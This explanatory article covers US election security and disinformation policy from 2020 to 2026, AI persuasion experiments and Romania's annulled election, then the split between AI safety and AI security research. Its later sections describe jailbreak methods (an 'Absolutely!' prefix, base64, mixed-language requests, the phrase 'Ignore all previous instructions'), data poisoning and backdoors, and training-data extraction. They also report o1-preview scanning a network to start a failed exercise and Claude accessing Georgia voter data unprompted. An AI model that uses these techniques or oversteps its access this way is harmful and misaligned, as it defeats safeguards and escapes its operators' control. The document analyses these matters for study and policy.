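By 2020, American officials had made much the same people responsible for protecting voting systems and correcting false stories about voting, even though the two jobs differ. Paper ballots can expose a faulty scanner, much as a map can expose a misread road sign, but no such check exists for voters' beliefs. By 2022, the year generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request) reached a mass public, opponents were challenging the decision to combine the two jobs in court.

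### Cooperation in 2020

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018, helped states protect their registration databases and other election systems. In 2020 it also ran a website called Rumor Control to correct false claims about voting. That year its staff also forwarded complaints from election officials to social media companies, so a county clerk who saw a Facebook post with the wrong election date didn't need a contact at the company.

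Four research groups outside government formed the Election Integrity Partnership. One was the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Renée DiResta worked and which Alex Stamos ran after leaving Facebook. The partnership resembled the information-sharing centre that DiResta and Jonathon Morgan had proposed in 2018. Its analysts opened a ticket for each rumour, tracked the rumour across platforms and sent some of the links to the companies. In *The Long Fuse* (2021), the partnership counted 639 tickets and reported that platforms had labelled, removed or restricted about 35 per cent of the links it sent them.

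Much of this material came from Americans posting under their own names, including the president. In 2017 Facebook had hoped to avoid judging political claims by looking for fake accounts, but that approach didn't work against a real politician who called the count fraudulent. The companies had to judge the claim itself, which made free speech objections much harder to avoid.

The dispute over the count was easier to settle. Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won by roughly 12,000 votes, which answered the accusation of fraud. The hand count also caught ordinary mistakes, including several thousand ballots that county workers had failed to scan or upload. President Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, during the hand count, days after election officials had jointly declared that they had no evidence of altered votes.

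### The lawsuit and the cuts

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials, arguing that the government had pressured platforms into censoring lawful speech. In July 2023 a district judge barred many contacts between officials and platforms. An appeals court narrowed his order, and the Supreme Court suspended the narrowed order while it considered the case.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), six of the nine justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. The court therefore did not decide when an official's request becomes censorship. By then CISA had stopped forwarding complaints, and Stanford was cutting back the Observatory after lawsuits and congressional inquiries.

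The second Trump administration made much deeper cuts to federal work on foreign influence and election security in 2025. In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down a centre that studied foreign influence. CISA lost about 1,000 employees, and the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of them for election officials, according to ABC News' *election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026).

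Officials defended several of these decisions as protecting free speech, but the cuts also affected work unrelated to speech. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) had found that nearly half of local election offices had at most one full-time employee. The Center welcomed CISA's plan to hire ten regional advisers who would explain good security practice to these offices. In February 2025 CISA put 17 election staff on leave, and the Associated Press reported that ten were regional specialists of this kind.

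Because one agency dealt with both hacked databases and false stories, a dispute over the stories also deprived counties of help with their databases. The merger's advocates had not considered this risk. A separate agency for database security might have fared no better under an administration that disputed the 2020 result, but it would have been harder to accuse of censorship.

### Volume, reach and votes in 2024

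Before the 2024 elections, Ronald Rivest told the Brennan Center that generative AI was "really an amplifier", because it lets an adversary produce more good material with less effort. He was predicting an increase in volume, but a fake affects an election only if it reaches people and changes how they vote or whether they vote.

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around major elections in 2024. The figure covers only what fact-checkers examined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied 78 uses of AI in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought that in most of the deceptive cases, somebody could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

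Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified only 27 pieces of AI-made disinformation that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. The best-known American fake was a phone message in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. It went to between 5,000 and 25,000 numbers. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

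None of these researchers measured an effect on votes. They found that few fakes spread widely, which makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one in a close race.

### An experiment with debating champions

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, because researchers decide who receives which message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with people. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI system, without being told which it was. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

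The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Many later returned after two long sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift compared with control, in points |
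|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

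The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

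### From a conversation to a campaign

These are large effects, but nobody can read the effect of a campaign from them. Suppose a campaign persuades a share *c* of voters to hold such a conversation, and each conversation shifts opinion by *d* points at the time of the vote. The average shift across all voters is then

$$\text{average shift} = c \times d$$

In the trial *c* was 1, because Hackenburg and colleagues recruited and paid the participants. Suppose a campaign reached only 1 per cent of five million voters, or 50,000 people, on the eve of the election. As a rough estimate, if each point of opinion shift changed one vote per hundred people reached, which is probably generous, a shift of 12.9 points would change 6,450 votes, or about 0.13 per cent of the total.

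When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. With a shift of 1.9 points, the invented campaign would change 950 votes. If a rival campaign used the same system, some of those changes would probably cancel out.

Opinions of candidates may also be harder to change than opinions of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

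Despite this calculation, AI persuasion could still change the result of a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. People may also start talking to chatbots about politics every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. For now, the main limit is that few voters are willing to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot.

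### Romania annuls an election

Romania's judges had to act on a claim of mass persuasion without any measurement of how far voters had been persuaded. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who was far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

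Two days later President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence summaries. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted attacks on election computers. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off, the court annulled the entire election.

The judges annulled the election because of the campaign, citing manipulation of voters, undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. They had validated the count four days earlier and did not find that anyone had altered it. They thus applied the remedy for a compromised count to an election in which, as far as anybody knew, officials had counted the ballots correctly.

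Georgescu had finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. Nobody showed that the TikTok campaign had won him that many votes. It was also unclear who was responsible, since Romanian journalists reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't verify it.

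The undeclared money was a sounder reason for the court to intervene. A court can compare a candidate's declared spending with his actual spending without deciding what voters would otherwise have believed. But a breach of the spending rules doesn't prove that the wrong candidate advanced. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

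### The American midterms of 2026

CISA published a 13-page election security plan on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms. Several states' chief election officials told the Associated Press that the agency no longer offered exercises or penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). Minnesota expected to pay private firms about $250,000 for such tests. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state disagreed and said some help had continued throughout, though he had also hired a departing CISA adviser. On election day, CISA cancelled the press briefing it had held at every midterm and presidential election since 2017, but a spokesman said the agency was stronger than ever, according to Excélsior's *Agencia de seguridad electoral de EU no ofrecerá ruedas de prensa hoy* (2026).

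Intruders tried to breach election-related systems. The Federal Election Commission, which publishes campaign spending, took its filing system offline on 26 October after an attempted breach. IBTimes UK's *US Election Security Alarm* (2026) reported that neither the attacker's identity nor any access to data had been confirmed. DiMolfetta's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026) described attempts against a state office. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* noted after the election that there was no sign anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

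Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had accessed the data without a human prompting it. Officials said there was no foul play. The incident did not fit the usual idea of either an attack or an accident.

The most prominent fault on election day was a scanner problem in Westchester County, New York. Voters handed their ballots to election workers to scan later, and some right-wing commentators called the problem a sign of fraud, according to NHPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). In KJZZ's interview *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), Krebs compared elections to an escalator, which becomes a staircase when it breaks. He also argued that attackers had turned to disinformation because hacking elections was difficult.

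There was more AI-made material than in 2024. CNA cites estimates from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Over 90 per cent of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, suggested that the advertisements might have failed partly because they were often absurd. That is his opinion, and the losing candidates might have done even worse without the advertisements, or better with ordinary ones.

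Foreign operations show why volume and reach should be measured separately. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger posted more than 150,000 times on X, targeting elections in three countries. Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reported that videos from another Russian network gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts, because the operators had inflated the numbers. A third network accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post drew more than 1.3 million views, though Talarico won. X removed the original posts, but NDTV's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation* reported that copies remained online.

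Chatbots had a limited audience as well. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 per cent of American adults had used one for election information. It also describes an audit in which chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly right 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and less often in Spanish. A wrong closing time can keep somebody from voting whether it comes from a chatbot's mistake or a hostile government's disinformation.

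Companies' safeguards were uneven. In 2026 tests, the Brennan Center found that chatbots consistently resisted election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-made images, sound or video, even their own, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

The federal cuts may have done harm even though the election was quiet. States had bought replacements for what was cut, AI companies had set up election teams, and Krebs thought that Russia was stretched thin by events in France, Poland and Israel. Some operations may also come to light later, as the Internet Research Agency's did in 2017.

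### Why paper outlasted the partnerships

States had mostly adopted paper ballots by the time of the cuts, and ending a federal programme could not undo that. The Brennan Center estimated that 93 per cent of voters used paper in 2022. Paper is also easy to defend politically, because it protects a losing candidate of either party against both faulty scanners and vote tampering.

The checks on that paper were much less complete. In 2022 only five states required risk-limiting audits, and eight required no post-election audit. In *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, Whelan (2026) argues that disinformation received most of the attention and funding while basic election technology stayed fragile. She points out that Anthropic gave about fifty organisations early access to an AI model that finds software flaws, and that none of them ran elections or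 supplied election technology. Her article gives no spending figures to support the claim about funding, but the audit figures suggest that election infrastructure, the better-understood half of the problem, still needed work.

The federal partnerships against false stories ended mainly for political reasons. No court had ruled them unlawful, and nobody had shown that sharing warnings was technically useless. But the political fight was harder for their defenders because they could not show how much the partnerships had helped. The Election Integrity Partnership could show how many links it had reported, but not how many votes that had protected. Georgia, by contrast, could show its critics several thousand ballots that its hand count had recovered.

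## Research on AI accidents and research on AI attacks, 2016 to 2025

Researchers have also separated accidents from attacks in machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. One group studied how these programs cause harm that nobody intends, and another studied how someone could deliberately make them fail. The groups mostly worked on different problems until about 2023, when users began getting chatbots to give responses that their safety training was meant to prevent. Both groups then had reason to study the same failure.

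### A robot that cleans offices

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design of real AI systems. They thought discussion of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that researchers could test immediately. They described five such problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

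Two of the problems arise when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, which is a *negative side effect*. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. This is *reward hacking*, or earning a reward without doing the intended job. A third problem is that checking whether the robot has met the right objective may take too much human effort. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people won't want to answer a question about every object on the floor. The last two problems come from learning. The robot may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or it may use a harsh factory cleaner in an office because it has only worked in factories. The office example illustrates *distributional shift*, a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use.

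These problems are hard even without an attacker. One remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it might also try to stop people from changing things. Another is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. But that measure gives very little weight to a button that can cut the power to a million homes, because the button has only two settings.

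"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) mentioned attackers near the end, in a list of related topics that also included privacy and fairness. The list had one question on security (what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system) and one on abuse (the use of such systems to harm people).

### Doctored pictures, poisoned data and leaked secrets

Other researchers had been working on the security question for some years. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition program give a completely different answer, and called such pictures *adversarial examples*. Many of them also fooled programs trained on different pictures, so an attacker may not need access to the program she wants to fool. Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to a physical object in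 2018 by putting stickers on a stop sign.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that these programs are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a largely linear way. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a program scores a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and then adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, making it brighter where the weight is positive and darker where it is negative. All 10,000 changes push the score the same way:

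$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out. The typical total is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

An attacker's change to an image has a hundred times the effect of random noise, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A program can therefore work well despite dust on the lens and still be easy to attack.

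In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. She may want to ruin the model or to install a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Earlier studies assumed that she controlled a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models of several sizes on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents in each case, whereas a fixed percentage would have required about 43 times as many for the largest dataset as for the smallest.

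Attackers can also get data out of a model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word by querying GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, even though each passage had appeared in only one training document. Larger models leaked more readily. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) extended such attacks to ChatGPT. It also covered *membership inference*, in which the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even this could be harmful if the data came from the patients of a psychiatric clinic.

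All these attacks fit older categories from computer security. Extraction is a breach of confidentiality, while poisoning and doctored pictures damage integrity. Qi and colleagues also mention "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible and so reduce its availability.

Misuse was also a security topic at first. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defined it as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and divided the threats into digital, physical and political.

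Funders also separated research on accidents from research on attacks. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, funded that work through its own programme.

Research on accidents and research on attacks were never completely separate. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks published a list of unsolved safety problems with Nicholas Carlini, who had led the work on GPT-2, and with John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that their list widened the scope of safety to include cyber threats that AI makes worse.

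### Why jailbreaks belong to both

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, some of it about making weapons or stealing cars. Its developer then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on a smaller set of examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers also adjust the model using people's ratings of answers. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote a 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models with human preferences, so this kind of safety training came partly from the research on accidents.

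A *jailbreak* is an input written to make an AI model ignore its trained or built-in restrictions. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt, gives two general reasons why jailbreaks work. One is that developers train a model for several objectives that can conflict. For example, a user may ask a forbidden question and add that the answer must begin with "Absolutely!" The added instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the answer has begun with "Absolutely!", the text is also unlikely to continue with a refusal.

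The other reason is that safety training doesn't cover everything a model learned in its original training. For instance, a model may have learned to read base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, without ever seeing a refusal written in it. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) asked a version of ChatGPT what tools they would need to break into a car. It refused when the whole exchange was in English, and also when it was all in Japanese. But when they asked in Japanese for an answer in English, it suggested a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver. They suspect that the safety training had examples in each language but none that mixed the two.

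Both reasons resemble problems on the 2016 list. Conflicting objectives are a fault in what the designer asked for, and an unfamiliar code or mixture of languages is a distributional shift. A bilingual user could get past the refusals by accident, while a jailbreaker does it on purpose. Developers had built the refusals as a safety measure, and jailbreakers attacked them as they would a security measure. Researchers who studied accidents knew how to train the refusals, and those who studied attacks knew how to test them.

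### Qi and colleagues' comparison

Qi and colleagues responded to this situation with a 2024 paper that compares safety and security along four dimensions. They want anyone who manages AI risks to address both explicitly.

| Dimension | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protecting | The outside world, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car | The system, such as its training data or its guardrails |
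| Threat model | Faults that nobody intended | Deliberate attacks |
| Framing of the problem | Average loss under expected conditions | The largest loss an attacker can cause |
| Governance and liability | Standards for preventing accidents; a company without guardrails may be liable for harm | Screening and defence; an attacker's act may relieve the company of liability |

The framing explains much of the trouble with safety training. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model, *x* for a request and ℓ for how bad the model's answer is. A developer collects a set *D* of forbidden requests and minimises the average badness of the answers:

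$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell(\theta,x)\right]$$

A defence called adversarial training assumes instead that somebody will alter each input in the worst way available, by a change δ from a set Δ of possible changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta,x+\delta)\right]$$

For images, Δ might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most 0.01. For text, it would have to include rewording, translation and codes that nobody has invented yet, and no developer can search all of those. Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which may make it less safe for everyone who is not attacking it.

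Some critics thought that jailbreaks hardly mattered, because a jailbroken chatbot of the time might give instructions for a bomb, but only naive and impractical ones. Qi and colleagues reply that a guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whether or not any harm follows. Studying the guardrail by itself also prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers might help a bomb-maker. This is a good argument for research on jailbreaks, but it is much less useful for deciding how urgently a company should fix a particular one, since that depends on what the jailbroken model can do. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so the critics' point is weaker now.

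Qi and colleagues argued that developers neglected security. As evidence, they counted words in the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety and can repeat one technical term dozens of times. But they also found that such reports seldom included a systematic study of the model's vulnerability to attack, and that early tests in which people tried to provoke harmful answers rarely used methods from research on attacks.

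They compare the liability of two imaginary companies. The first installs no guardrails, and its model causes harm. In the United States it could be liable, with caveats. The second follows the best practice of its industry, but users defeat its guardrails to do harm. A court might decide that the users' act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that no settled best practice exists for stopping such attacks, a defence that becomes easier the worse the whole industry is at security. The European rule on foreseeable attacks, which Leverett and colleagues described for products, makes this defence harder, since jailbreaks have been foreseeable for years.

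The same mixture appears in attempts to label AI-generated text with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect. A watermark helps when nobody tries to remove it, as when a student pastes in a chatbot's paragraph unchanged. But a determined person can reword the text until the pattern disappears. Qi and colleagues think lawmakers often write rules that suit the first situation and expect them to work in the second.

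### What counts as safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University, distinguishes safety problems from security problems by intent alone. A chatbot has a safety problem if it gives dangerous medical advice because of errors in its training data, and a security problem if it gives the same advice because an attacker tampered with its instructions. The two problems have different remedies.

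The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats misuse as a safety problem. Lin's talk on *AI Safety vs. AI Security* quotes its definition of a safe system as one that avoids harmful outputs, including "being used for nefarious purposes". The report defines security more narrowly, as resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarises the report's three groups of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* kept those groups. Its chapter on malicious use covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its chapter on malfunctions covers unreliability and loss of control. The disagreement with Lin, Sun and Shroff is therefore partly about labels, since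 the report also separates deliberate from accidental harm, though it places both under safety.

Hendrycks and his co-authors treated many security problems as part of safety, while at least one security specialist has called safety a part of security. Khlaaf, who also criticises how AI researchers borrow methods from safety engineering, separates safety and security from *alignment*, the effort to make a system's goals match what people want.

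| Case | By what needs protecting | By intent | By the International AI Safety Report's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants documents that make a chatbot give dangerous medical advice | Security failure in the data, then a safety failure for the patient | Security | Both |
| A curious user breaks a guardrail for fun | Security failure, perhaps with no harm | Uncertain | Safety, if the answer is dangerous |
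| A model misbehaves although nobody asked it to | Safety, if it harms anyone outside the system | Safety | Safety |

Even a poisoned dataset can be hard to identify as an attack. Suppose a developer finds a few hundred documents that recommend the wrong dose of a drug. Somebody may have planted them, or one website may have copied an error many times. The model gives the same bad advice either way, and the developer needs to remove the documents before finding out who wrote them. Intent matters more for prevention. Accidental errors tend to differ from one another, and good data will often dilute them, whereas an attacker can put the same error in every document. Souly and colleagues' result means that the developer can't count on the quantity of good data to dilute planted documents.

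The curious user is harder to classify. Suppose somebody asks in base64 how to cut down a stop sign, with no intention of doing it. She means to break the guardrail but not to hurt anyone, so a definition based on intent has to specify which intention counts. Lin, Sun and Shroff's description of an adversary includes people who pursue "unauthorized objectives", so she probably counts as one. Qi and colleagues left such users in a grey area and give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Users taught it to post offensive messages within 16 hours, and many presumably did so for amusement. An engineer can ignore such users' motives, because a criminal could type the same words.

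The example of a model that misbehaves unprompted comes from OpenAI's own tests of o1-preview, a model it released in 2024. Williams-King and colleagues describe how the model was taking part in a hacking exercise, in which it had to find a secret text on a practice computer. The practice computer failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled such computers and used it to start the exercise. Williams-King and colleagues class this as reward hacking, like the robot that switches off its camera, and by intent it is plainly a safety matter because no human attacker was involved. Yet the obvious precautions are isolated networks and passwords on internal services, which are a security engineer's job. (More recent AI agents have got into computers that belong to other organisations.)

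### The case for two disciplines

Lin, Sun and Shroff defend the distinction with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a number she calculates from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation. If noise on the line has altered the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can replace the message and calculate a new checksum, and Bob will notice nothing. To stop her, Alice has to use a formula that also depends on a secret key. An engineer who thinks only about noise will choose the public formula and wrongly believe the message is protected.

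Safety and security problems may also need different people. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the software company Red Hat, argues that a security vulnerability is already in the software when somebody finds it, and then needs a quick repair. A safety hazard can develop over years as expectations change, and an answer may offend one group but not another. Deciding how to respond may require ethicists, policymakers and the public. The paper recommends separate but parallel teams within one system of risk management.

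Their contrast is weaker than it looks, because a model's bias may also be present from the first day. Only people's judgement of whether it counts as a fault changes later. They also concede that managing safety and security entirely separately would leave some risks unidentified, and that attacks on a model's instructions make the two harder to distinguish.

Qi and colleagues offer a more practical reply, based on medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage their devices' risks under a general safety framework, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. If a law on "AI safety" doesn't mention attackers, an official from a field that separates safety from security may assume somebody else is dealing with them. Confusing the terms can hurt researchers too.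 In the talk, Lin quotes an unnamed source's complaint that a funder had declined every proposal about *secure* learning-enabled systems.

These examples support naming both subjects in a law or a budget, which is easier if people keep two words. The distinction also helps developers report test results. A filter that a skilled attacker can bypass may still prevent accidents by stopping many ordinary users from receiving harmful answers. A developer can describe such a filter accurately by reporting one result for ordinary use and another for deliberate attack, whatever the tests are called, rather than simply calling it safe or useless. People still had not agreed on the words at the end of 2025, when the network equipment company Cisco (2025) described both terms as inconsistently defined and proposed its own definitions.

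### Attack, patch and attack again

Williams-King and colleagues, including Bengio, argue that safety training has fallen into a cycle familiar from computer security. Someone finds an attack, the developer patches only that attack, and someone finds another.

Their main comparison is with memory errors in languages such as C. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 numbers and stores a different value right after them. If a bug lets the program write a 101st number, it overwrites that value, and an attacker who controls what the program writes may be able to take over the computer. Such errors make up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of patches. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct or to use a language that rules out the error.

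A language model has a similar weakness because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's words as a single piece of text. For 22 months, until July 2024, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could defeat the instructions that developers gave to OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI then trained its models to give some instructions priority over others. This made the trick harder but did not strictly separate the developer's instructions from the user's words, and other jailbreaks kept exploiting the confusion between them. Alice's secret key has no obvious counterpart here, because the model has to read and interpret Eve's message to do its job.

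Attacking a model also takes less work than defending it. A new jailbreak needs only a new prompt, and bloggers keep lists of prompts that work, while a defence may require further training. Image recognition is a discouraging precedent. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King and colleagues reported that some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples had produced no satisfactory long-term defence. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled methods, such as having a simple program check a mathematical proof that an action is harmless before the model carries it out.

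Greater care can make ordinary software far more reliable. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines and reduced the error rate to 0.01 per thousand lines, or about four errors in all. At the usual rate of 15 to 50 per thousand, the program would have had 6,000 to 20,000. But people wrote that code and could inspect it, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in the same way. A proof that a model is harmless would also need a precise definition of harm, which Williams-King and colleagues admit is hard to give.

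The comparison with patching is also imperfect. A software patch usually removes one identifiable mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine learning come from data rather than a programmer's logic, which makes them harder to pin down, though often easy to exploit. After retraining, a developer may not know whether the flaw is gone or whether one wording has just stopped triggering it. Fixes can be easier to distribute, however, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, while Fiat Chrysler had to post USB drives to car owners.

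The prediction has held up so far. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still consistently found ways around the safeguards of leading models, although companies could usually fix a jailbreak once they knew about it. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had found a single jailbreak that produced forbidden material about cyberattacks in response to every query the institute tried.

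Developers and governments have also borrowed more from computer security, especially its ways of reporting flaws. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, examined how far those methods could work for AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies thought new OpenAI and Anthropic schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws could be useful. According to Professional Security, they also suggested principles for running such schemes, based partly on the institute's experience judging a contest in which people attacked AI agents.

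*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no way to report a flaw and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still complaining that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

The standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak qualifies if a guardrail's integrity counts, as Qi and colleagues say it should. But the catalogue has no obvious place for a report that a chatbot gives wrong doses to ordinary patients, even though that flaw could kill people.

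## Who is responsible for AI safety and security, 2023 to 2026

When chatbots became popular, no regulator did for AI models what NHTSA did for cars. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models, but neither institute could keep a model off the market. Both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The European Union and California wrote laws that gave AI companies both safety and security duties.

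### Britain changes a word

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out the British government's plan to test AI models in four areas. The first was misuse, such as help with weapons, cybercrime or disinformation. The second was harm to society, including biased answers, discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological effects. The third was the strength of AI systems' safeguards, which the institute would test by attacking them. The fourth was abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as a system deceiving its human operators or copying itself. The institute would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

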